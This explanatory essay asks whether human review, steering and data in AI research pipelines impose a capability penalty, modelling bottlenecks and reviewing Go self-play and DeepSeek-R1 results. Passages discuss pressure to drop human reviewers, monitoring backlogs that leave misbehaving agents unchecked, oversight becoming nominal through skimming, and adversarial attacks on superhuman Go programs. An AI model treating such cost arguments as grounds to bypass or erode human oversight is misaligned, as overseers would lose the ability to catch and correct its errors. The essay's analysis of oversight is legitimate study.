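# Is there a capability penalty for keeping humans involved in AI research pipelines?

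## What counts as human involvement, and what would count as a penalty

Until recently, people did nearly all the work of designing, training and testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A growing share is now done by agents, which are AI models that carry out many steps on their own, using tools such as a code editor. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by Anthropic that its Claude models led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" here means that the agent completes most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct and approve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar shift at OpenAI, where agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the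 research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

Some observers think that the people who remain are a handicap. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research set out the reasoning to warn about where it leads. A process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so once agents do most of the work, the steps people still do limit its speed. A company that removes people from those steps then pulls ahead of one that keeps them. A capability penalty is the loss in speed or quality that human involvement causes, compared with the same work done without it. Where involvement helps, the penalty is negative.

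The size of the penalty matters because the people who slow the work down may also catch its mistakes. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a July 2025 workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They expect automation to leave less time for human review and competition to push companies to automate quickly, even if they dislike the effects. A large penalty would add to that pressure, but if the penalty were negative, companies would have a selfish reason to keep their reviewers.

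### From a question to a paper

An AI research pipeline is the series of steps that produces an AI research result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, including tasks as specific as watching a training run for early signs of trouble.

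A hypothetical team wants to know whether removing near-duplicate documents from a small language model's training text makes the model better at arithmetic. Someone has to choose this question over others. A person may do so alone, or an agent may propose a dozen questions and a person pick one. Testing it requires deciding what counts as a near-duplicate, how large the models should be, which arithmetic test to use, and how many repeat runs are needed to tell an effect from luck. An agent can write the code for all this in minutes, but most of the training text was written by people for other purposes.

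The runs take two days, during which someone or something must notice if a machine fails. The filtered model scores three points higher. Removing the duplicates may have caused the gain, or the filter may have also removed badly written pages. A researcher who thinks of the second explanation will ask for another run, and the project goes back to the design stage. At the end, somebody decides whether the result is sound enough to publish, or to change how the company trains its next large model.

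*The Agentic Researcher* (2026) recommends a workflow in which a person supplies the idea and a plan, including the goals, the measures of success and the approaches that have already failed. The agent then runs experiments and analyzes the results in a loop for hours or days. The researcher occasionally reads its report and changes the priorities while the agent keeps working. A person can therefore be involved at many points without pausing the pipeline.

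### Four roles

People enter such a project in four roles: they supply training data, design the method, steer the work, or review and approve it. (Someone can also write the code and launch the runs by hand, but Pistillo and colleagues judge that the leading companies have almost finished handing that over.)

Human data means records of human behaviour, such as expert games or written solutions, that a system learns from. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself, but people designed its network, search procedure and training method. Its success is evidence about the value of human games as teaching material, but it provides very little evidence about whether human researchers hold research back, because human researchers built it. King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that people usually define the problem, select the training data and set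 the measure of success for systems that predict things such as protein structures.

Designers do their part before a run starts, so a slow designer doesn't keep machines waiting, but a poor design choice can limit everything built on it. Agents have also taken over less of design than of other work. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes the workflow behind an openly published model for mathematics and search. Agents planned and ran experiments by themselves within goals that people had set, but people still at least approved every consequential decision about the model's architecture and learning algorithm. An experiment in which agents tune a fixed design doesn't test whether people or agents should have created that design.

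Steering happens while the work is under way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. This is a correlation, but it is evidence against the idea that human involvement can only reduce what an AI system achieves. It leaves open whether the same expert would improve the results by checking the finished code.

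When reviewers check code that an AI wrote, the arrangement fits the level of automation that *AutoResearch AI* (2026) calls "human-verified, AI-executed", in which the AI does substantial parts of the research and a person keeps the authority to accept the outcome. The penalty depends heavily on whether the pipeline has an approval gate, a point where it waits until a person approves, corrects or rejects what it has produced. A reviewer at a gate may hold up a thousand machines overnight, but one who only reads the logs the next morning causes no delay.

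Steering and review together make up human oversight when the people involved can correct or stop the work. Chan and colleagues require overseers to understand the process and exercise informed control over it. By that standard, someone who approves code they cannot follow provides no oversight. Waiting for their approval delays the work without any benefit, but researchers who measured only the delay could not distinguish this approval from a useful review.

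### The penalty as a comparison

For any score on which higher is better, the penalty is a subtraction:

$$\text{penalty} = \text{score without the human} - \text{score with the human}$$

When the measure is time or money, a penalty means that the version with human involvement uses more of it. The hard part is making sure the two versions do the same work, which requires the same task, AI model and budget. The budget is easy to forget. A reviewer's salary could pay for more computing, so a fair test lets the version without the reviewer spend that money.

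Figures on how much research AI does don't measure the penalty. The measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* cover how much of the work AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and where the computing power goes. None of them compares a project with and without its human steps. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates an agent's autonomy (how far it acts without a user) from its capability (how well it performs). A company can hand a task to an agent because the agent does it better, or because the agent does it slightly worse but at a hundredth of the price.

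Human involvement can affect a pipeline's speed (the time until a result arrives), quality (how good the result is), cost (wages and computing) and reliability (how often the pipeline delivers something usable). It can worsen one of these measures while improving another. Suppose an agent alone needs 10 hours per attempt and 60% of its attempts are usable. With a reviewer at a gate, each attempt takes 14 hours, which is 40% longer, and 90% are usable. If the team repeats failed attempts until one succeeds, the agent alone needs on average 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 16.7 hours per usable result, while the agent and reviewer need 14 ÷ 0.9, or about 15.6. The reviewer therefore adds a time penalty to each attempt but reduces the average time needed to get a usable result.

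Cost can also change separately. The reviewer may have spent twenty minutes of the four extra hours reading and the rest asleep. A second reviewer on another shift would then remove most of the delay. Quality can suffer while reliability improves if a cautious reviewer rejects every odd-looking idea, including the one that would have worked best.

### Three comparisons

Most experiments on people working with AI do not measure the penalty, because they compare the human-AI pair with the wrong baseline. The hypothetical scores below show what each comparison can reveal.

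| | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Together minus human alone | Together minus AI alone | Together minus the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is stronger | 60 | 80 | 72 | +12 | −8 | −8 |
| Human is stronger | 80 | 60 | 75 | −5 | +15 | −5 |

When the AI is stronger, the human and AI together score 12 points higher than the human alone, and a headline could fairly say that AI helps people. But they score 8 points lower than the AI alone. An experiment that compares them only with the human alone can never show this capability penalty, however large it is.

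Comparing a human-AI pair with the better of the two working alone can show a penalty for keeping people involved, but only when the AI is the better one. When the human is better, the pair scores 5 points below the human alone because the AI is involved, and removing the human would lower the score by another 15.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies), named two of these outcomes. Human augmentation means that the pair beats the human alone, and human-AI synergy means that it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same authors, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. Pairs scored 0.53 higher than humans alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of the human or the AI working alone. Both figures are on a standardised scale, which divides the difference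 between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results could support that second figure, since the other experiments never tested the AI by itself. The average penalty in those experiments is at most about 0.35, because the better of the two can never score below the AI alone, so the shortfall against the AI alone must be the same or smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues add that putting speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale does not make them equally valuable to a decision-maker.

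### How experiments isolate the human contribution

A randomised trial assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance. Without random assignment, records can be very misleading. If a company's human-approved projects take twice as long as its automated ones, approval may be slow, or staff may have kept the hardest projects for themselves. Random assignment spreads the hard projects roughly evenly across the groups, and more evenly as the trial grows. Chan and colleagues propose trials with three groups (people, AI, and the two together) and with rules set in advance for what the people may do. They also want the participants' skill reported, because the gap between the groups will vary with it. Such trials are expensive because they need skilled researchers as participants.

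An ablation takes fewer resources. It removes one component of a system to measure what that component contributes. For example, removing the approval gate from an automated pipeline and rerunning the same tasks is an ablation of the reviewer. The result holds only if the rest of the system stays the same. If an automatic test catches the same errors as the reviewer, removing either one alone changes nothing, so each looks useless even though removing both would let those errors through.

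Research on games often reports Elo ratings, a scale of playing strength on which only differences carry meaning. A player with a lead of $d$ points has an expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

An Elo lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 0.64 per game, a lead of 200 to 0.76 (equivalent to winning about three games in four), and a lead of 400 to 0.91. If a program trained without human games rates 200 points above an otherwise identical program trained with them, the penalty for using human data is 200 points of playing strength. The rating doesn't measure how much computing each program needed to reach that strength.

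Games are checkable tasks, meaning a program can score the result reliably, as it can with a verified proof. An open-ended task, such as finding out why a model fails on long documents, needs judgement to assess. Chan and colleagues expect well-defined work that splits into parallel parts to favour AI alone, and ambiguous work over long periods to favour people and AI together, so the choice of tasks can largely determine the answer. The success rate of OpenAI's agents varies widely by task. They complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models, according to OpenAI figures reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

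The distinction also affects what "AI alone" can mean. The agent in the earlier example could retry its failed attempts only because it received feedback on which ones had failed. On a checkable task, a program provides this feedback at almost no cost. On an open-ended task, an experimenter usually has human experts grade the results and counts their hours as part of the study. A company using the same pipeline would have to pay for those hours, find an AI judge it trusted, or proceed without knowing which results were good.

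## What simple models of a research cycle predict

The usual argument that people slow down AI research uses a result from computer engineering. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can be split among them, so the rest soon takes up most of the running time. Similarly, if machines do one part of a research cycle and people do the rest, the people's part soon takes up most of the time as the machines get faster.

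### A fixed step in a faster cycle

Suppose that a cycle contains 90 hours of work that a machine can do and 10 hours of human review, and that the next cycle can't start until the review ends. If the machine work runs $s$ times faster than it used to, the cycle takes $90/s + 10$ hours with the review and $90/s$ hours without it. Dividing one by the other shows how many times longer the review makes the cycle:

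$$\frac{90/s + 10}{90/s} = 1 + \frac{s}{9}$$

| Speed of machine work | Hours with review | Hours without review | How many times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 90 | 1.1 |
| 2 times faster | 55 | 45 | 1.2 |
| 20 times faster | 14.5 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 | 0.9 | 12.1 |

The reviewer spends the same ten hours in every row. The relative penalty grows only because the rest of the cycle shrinks.

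Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the general form of Amdahl's law to AI agents. If a share $p$ of the work runs $s$ times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With $p = 0.9$, as in the example, the cycle can run at most ten times faster, even if the machine work takes no time.

Pistillo and colleagues use the law to explain why the pressure to remove people grows as a company automates. If the ten hours consist of five two-hour checks and the machine work takes 4.5 hours, dropping the first check shortens the cycle from 14.5 hours to 12.5, a speed-up of 1.16 times. Dropping the last of the five also saves two hours, but it shortens the cycle from 6.5 hours to 4.5, a larger speed-up of 1.44 times.

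Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the company's staff began to produce more code with AI. This bottleneck isn't necessarily a capability penalty. Amdahl's law accounts for the time a review takes, but not for how skipping the review would change what the pipeline produces.

### When review pays for itself

Success rates supply that term. A team that repeats failed attempts spends on average $T/q$ hours per success, where $T$ is the length of a cycle and $q$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Review therefore saves time when

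$$\frac{q_{\text{with}}}{q_{\text{without}}} > \frac{T_{\text{with}}}{T_{\text{without}}}$$

In words, review pays when it raises the success rate by a larger factor than it lengthens the cycle.

This example uses invented success rates of 60% with review and 20% without it. When the machine work runs at twice its original speed, the team gets a success every 92 hours with review and every 225 hours without it. At twenty times the original speed, the figures are 24.2 and 22.5 hours, so dropping the reviewer is slightly better. The two options are equal at eighteen times the original speed. Review triples the success rate per attempt at both speeds, but at the higher speed the agent can retry quickly enough to make up for its failures.

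Review also has less room to help as agents become more reliable. If an agent alone succeeds 60% of the time, even a perfect reviewer can multiply that rate by only 1.67, and the break-even speed falls from eighteen times to six.

The same comparison applies to steering. A researcher who steers a project adds time to every cycle but may reduce the number of cycles it needs. If a project needs 10 cycles of 14.5 hours with steering and 40 cycles of 4.5 hours without it, steering shortens the project from 180 hours to 145.

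The rule assumes, however, that the team notices every failure. On an open-ended task, the reviewer may be the only one who would, and without a reviewer the pipeline builds its next experiment on a wrong result. Suppose that three cycles build on one another, that all three have to be right, and that the team finds out only at the end whether they are. At the rates above, the chance of this is 21.6% with review and 0.8% without. Even with machine work at twenty times its original speed, the team needs about 200 hours for each correct chain with review and about 1,690 without it. Dropping the reviewer therefore makes a correct chain take about eight times as long, whereas it saved a little time when failures showed up immediately.

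Liang does a similar calculation for longer chains of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 36.6% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. By Liang's formula, a person has to check this agent's work every 22 steps to keep an 80% chance that each stretch between checks is free of errors. If the agent gets 99.9% of steps right, a check every 223 steps is enough. The ten hours of review could therefore fall as agents improve.

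### How much of the delay is real

The worked cycle also assumes that everything stops while one person reads. If five reviewers divide the reading equally, the review takes two hours instead of ten, and the fast cycle takes 6.5 hours, about 1.4 times as long as the 4.5 hours it takes without review. A company can also run three projects in turn, each with its own reviewer, so that the machines work on one while people read the results of the others. The machines are then busy for 13.5 of every 14.5 hours. Each project still waits for its review, but most of the penalty is now the cost of paying reviewers rather than idle machine time.

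A machine can also do some of the reviewing. Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Such a review adds very little time.

Idle agents aren't by themselves evidence of lost progress, because a paused session wastes little computing capacity if another job can use the chips. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. At face value, this means sessions could take as little as a fifth of the time if nobody had to respond. But *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the figure as 80% of session delays, and we can't calculate the total length of the delays from that share. The number comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and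 colleagues, 2026), which doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, as Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*.

Limited computing power can make the human delay matter much less. Suppose that 30 of the 90 machine hours are training runs that faster coding doesn't shorten. If the other 60 hours of work run twenty times faster, the cycle takes 43 hours with review and 33 without, so review makes it 1.3 times as long instead of 3.2. And if a company always has more experiments than its chips can run, a project that waits for approval frees capacity for another. OpenAI saw something like this in August 2026, when new security restrictions cut the computing allocated to experiments on its Astra-class models by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing. This case involved security rules rather than human review,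 and the replacement experiments may have been less valuable.

Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size, but teams may also use faster machines to do more rather than to finish sooner. Liang cites Gustafson's 1988 counterpoint that people tend to take on bigger jobs when they have more processors. A team whose machines are twenty times faster might keep the 90 machine hours and do twenty times as much in each cycle. If review still takes 10 hours, the cycle takes 100 hours instead of 90, a penalty of only 11%. But if the reviewer has to check everything, review takes 200 hours and the cycle takes 290 hours instead of 90, which is again 3.2 times as long.

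So a lot depends on whether the amount of human review grows with the amount of work. Liang argues that it usually does, because meaningful checking requires a person to inspect at least a fixed share of the output. The model assumes this and does not show it. Liang also names exceptions, such as mathematical proofs and code with good tests, which a program can check however long they are.

### Reviewers near full load

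Even a short review can cause a long delay if the reviewer has other things to read first. Suppose that a team handles one result at a time and can get through 10 a day on average, that results arrive at random, and that some take longer to review than others. In the standard queueing model for this situation, the average time from a result's arrival to the end of its review is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

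where $\mu$ is the number of results the team can review per day and $\lambda$ is the number that arrive. With 8 arrivals a day, a result waits half a day. With 9.5 it waits two days, so 19% more work has quadrupled the wait. With 9.9 it waits ten days. The review itself takes only a tenth of a day on average, and the rest is time in the queue. Reviewers can't save up a quiet morning to use on a busy afternoon, and a team near full load has few quiet mornings in which to catch up.

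If 10 or more results arrive each day, the queue never settles. At 12 a day, the backlog would grow by two results daily. Pistillo and colleagues give an example based on Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, where people review about 50 flagged transcripts a week. At that rate, the reviewers would need nearly two years to clear an incident that produced 5,000 flags, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency. The agents don't need these reviewers' approval to proceed, so a backlog would not delay the work, but it would leave misbehaving agents free to carry on.

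More staff can remove much of this delay. A second team of the same size, drawing on the same queue, would cut the two-day wait at 9.5 arrivals to about an eighth of a day. But the number of agents can grow faster than a company can hire. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026 interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Researchers could use the time they save to review more, but Chan and colleagues point out that they may use it to advance capabilities instead, which creates more to oversee.

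Reviewers who can't keep up are likely to start skimming. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) warns that the volume of AI output could overwhelm overseers long before its difficulty does. Skimming shortens the cycle, but it also lowers the success rate with review towards the rate without review.

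### Whether people should stay in the cycle

Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, make the most direct case against a penalty. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, they argue that keeping people in AI research is both faster and safer than removing them. In what they call co-improvement, developers build AI systems specifically to do research with people, from choosing problems to analysing errors. They contrast this with self-improvement, in which a system improves itself without human involvement.

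They give several reasons to expect it to be faster. People and AI systems are currently good at different things, and AI isn't mature enough to improve itself fully on its own. They also think progress depends on new paradigms that nobody has found yet. They note that past advances, such as the ImageNet image collection and the AlexNet network that learned from it, took researchers a lot of effort and many dead ends. Finally, they expect AI to become a better research partner if developers train it for that, as they did with coding. They offer no experiment comparing the two approaches.

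The argument that human involvement speeds up research depends mostly on the claim that AI is still immature. If AI alone almost never succeeds at a piece of research, then $q_{\text{without}}$ is close to zero, and waiting for a person is worthwhile however fast the machines are. OpenAI's figures offer some support, because over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in its research organisation involved at least one human intervention, though some of them might have succeeded anyway. But the argument weakens as agents improve, and Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas.

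The history of paradigm shifts is weaker support, because people made those discoveries when no AI could have competed with them. Anthropic also disputes how much such shifts matter. It says that they arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If that is right, human ideas could be indispensable every few years without justifying a pause in every cycle.

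There is better evidence that people and AI have complementary skills. Anthropic took moments from real research sessions and had a Claude model judge whether another model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. At 129 moments where the researcher had gone off course, the judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong move, it preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time. A team that always followed the better suggestion would beat either the researcher or the model alone. But Anthropic sorted the moments with hindsight, and a team in the middle of a project would have to guess which kind it was facing.

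The safety part of the argument does not depend on people being faster. Weston and Foerster expect an autonomous system to pursue badly specified goals, and people who take part at every step have more chances to notice and correct this. In terms of the three-cycle example, they expect human involvement to make hidden failures visible.

Other researchers expect that removing people would speed progress up sharply. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views fell into two camps, and much of the disagreement was about bottlenecks. The report distinguishes four pictures of what might happen:

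- **Explosion:** AI takes over more and more of the research, and its boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20% to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times. Faster progress soon overcomes whatever was hard to automate.
- **Fizzle:** Automation spreads in the same way, but each round of effort yields too little to keep the acceleration going, and capabilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law:** Some activities resist automation, such as devising whole new research programmes or operating data centres. They limit the overall pace, and people stay closely involved.
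- **Expanding pie:** Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that AI can't do yet. Research may move very fast, but people remain central to it.

For a 100-hour research cycle to run 1,000 times faster, everything in it has to fit into six minutes. Neither a human approval gate nor a two-hour training run fits in that time, so removing people is necessary for such a speed-up but far from sufficient. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), similarly argues that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results.

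The argument that Amdahl's law will keep progress manageable assumes that the automated share of the work stays fixed. But Toner and colleagues found that each new generation of models takes on tasks that previously needed people. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% lifts the ceiling on the speed-up from 10 times to 100. In both scenarios where people stay involved, they stay because AI can't do their part. They limit the pace but impose no capability penalty, because the work would stop without them.

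Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the matter in advance, because each camp can explain away evidence that doesn't fit its view. When a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, one camp blames a lack of general intelligence and the other blames poor software tools that someone will soon fix.

A recent measurement has the same problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal company data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next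 year. But in the worked cycle, where the speed-up can never exceed ten times, the machine work has to run only 2.25 times faster to double the overall pace. A doubling should therefore appear early on whether or not the speed-up has a limit.

Genewein and colleagues also describe how acceleration could stall after people are no longer involved in the research. A system that improves itself needs a way to tell whether each change helped, and nobody yet knows how to provide that feedback quickly and reliably for general abilities beyond the human level. One partial remedy they list is to have AI help human evaluators work faster, which would shorten the review while keeping people involved.

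## Go, mathematical reasoning and learning rules: training without human examples

In the board game Go, the rules determine the winner, so a self-improving program can easily check whether a change has helped. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, learned the game this way without seeing any human moves. DeepMind had also built strong Go programs that did learn from human games, so comparing them with AlphaGo Zero gives an estimate of how using people as a source of training data affects playing strength.

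### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a loop built around one neural network. The network takes a board position and outputs a list of probabilities, $p$, for the possible moves and a number, $v$, between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player about to move will win. The network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

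Before each move, the program searches through 1,600 possible continuations of the game, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each step of a continuation it follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q + U, \qquad U \propto \frac{P}{1+N}$$

Here $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to, $P$ is the probability the network gave the move, and $N$ is how often the search has tried it. The search therefore favours moves that have led to good positions and moves that the network rated highly but the search has rarely tried. When a continuation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. When the search ends, the program converts the visit counts into new move probabilities, $\pi$. These are usually much better than the network's own because they take account of the positions that follow each move.

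The program plays both sides to the end of the game and records the winner as $z$, which is 1 for the positions where the winner was to move and −1 for the others. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If the network estimates 0.6 for a player who goes on to lose, the term is 2.56, but with an estimate of −0.6 it would be 0.16. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search, so if the network gives a move 5% and the search gives it 60%, training raises the network's figure. The last term keeps the weights small, which discourages the network from memorising individual games.

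A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better targets to learn from. The search still matters after training. The finished network had a rating of 3,055 when it played the move it ranked highest without searching, and 5,185 with the search.

The loop also selected the network that generated its training games without human review. Each new version played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them.

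### How much of the gain came from dropping human games

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first training run, which lasted three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after several months of training. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips to AlphaGo Lee's 48. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the gain mainly to the new learning method, which was no longer limited by human knowledge.

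The 100 to 0 result can't support that explanation on its own, because the two programs' networks also differed in ways unrelated to human games. AlphaGo Lee used an older type of network, with separate networks for choosing moves and predicting the winner. Silver and colleagues tested both differences by training four networks on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Switching to the newer type, a residual network, added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks into one added about 600 more.

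AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the same network design, learning algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero. But its training began with human games, and it used input features designed by people, such as hints about the tactical situation, as well as rollouts, which are fast simulated games that help to evaluate a position. A second AlphaGo Zero, with a larger network and 40 days of training, reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for Master and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points ahead of AlphaGo Lee, but Master was already 1,119 points ahead with the human material, so dropping that material can account for only the remaining 327 points.

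AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 Elo points over Master predicts an average score of about 0.87 per game. It won their 100-game match 89 to 11. The ratings came from games with five seconds per move, but the match allowed each side two hours, so the lead didn't depend on fast play.

This 327-point gap is the best available estimate of the penalty for using human material in Go, but part of it may come from the designed features and the rollouts rather than the human games. Silver and colleagues also don't report how long Master trained, so part of the gap may be due to a longer training run for AlphaGo Zero.

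They removed the differences in design in another experiment. They trained a network identical to AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves in human games from an online Go server. This player was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting what professionals would play, with 54.3% of moves right against 49.0% for the three-day AlphaGo Zero. (Silver and colleagues write that it also predicted the winners of professional games better, but their error figures, 0.207 against 0.177, favour AlphaGo Zero.)

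Whether human games helped or hurt therefore depended on the training time. They gave a head start of less than a day, which would have helped a team that had to stop after a few hours. However, the human-trained player only imitated human games and did not improve through self-play. Master learned from human games and then improved through self-play, so it is a better guide to what a developer loses by starting from human games.

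Silver and colleagues note that their method applies most directly to games between two opponents who can both see the whole game, and neither StarCraft nor Diplomacy fits that description.

### Weaknesses that people could exploit

Human beginners meet ladders, a type of capture, early, but AlphaGo Zero learned to read them only late in its training. More capable Go programs have had odder gaps in their play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which also learns by playing itself. The researchers trained a second program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

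The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best humans. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. It did not play good Go in general, and human amateurs beat it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

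One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games, then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online without help from a computer. The researcher won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the trick also works against five other superhuman programs.

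KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from hand-written positions that contained such rings. This brought human-supplied material back into training, and the original attack stopped working. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a new attacker that won 56% of games against the improved version, even when that version searched very deeply. They then trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. A fresh attacker with less than 5% of the defender's computing still won 81% of games at a moderate search setting. A program with a different type of network had the weakness too, which left self-play as a likely cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its blind spots.

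It is unclear whether human games would have prevented this, because neither team attacked two programs that differed only in whether they had started from human games. There may also be an automatic remedy. In experiments with several smaller games, *GARIP* (2026) traced the problem to training that cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new strategy beats the last but loses to an older one. Plain self-play produced players that were hard to exploit in a game without such cycles. In games that had them, training against a moving average of past strategies made the players more robust.

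The attacks are stronger evidence about reviewers than about training data. Tseng and colleagues note that novices can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, so a program can be superhuman on average and still make a mistake that an ordinary player would recognise. AlphaGo Zero's 55% gate and Elo rating would not reveal such a mistake, because both come from games against other programs that play normally.

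### Mathematical reasoning with and without worked examples

A program can also check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run code against tests. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used such checks to train a language model to reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek had until then followed the usual method of training a model to imitate worked solutions and then improving it by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the team skipped the imitation because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might restrict what the model would try.

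For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each one a reward for being correct and another for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places. The training method then compared each answer's reward, $r_i$, with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and four are correct. Each correct answer gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones, without anyone telling it how to reason. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

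On AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high school maths students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. During training, the model began to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches, although it had been given no worked examples of how to do so.

R1-Zero still relied on a great deal of human data. It began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of web pages and e-books, including much mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues credit this text with giving the model plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves, R1-Zero skipped only the later step of training on worked solutions.

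R1-Zero also had faults that mattered to users. It mixed English and Chinese within one line of reasoning, produced text that was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and answering general questions. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the team therefore added thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style before the reinforcement learning. Later stages added examples of other kinds of work, along with rewards based on what users prefer. For tasks that no program could score reliably, the team used human annotation to create training examples.

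The scores at successive stages show what changed:

| Test | R1-Zero | Examples only | Examples, then first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, Chinese mathematics olympiad (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
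| Codeforces, programming (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, user preference (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

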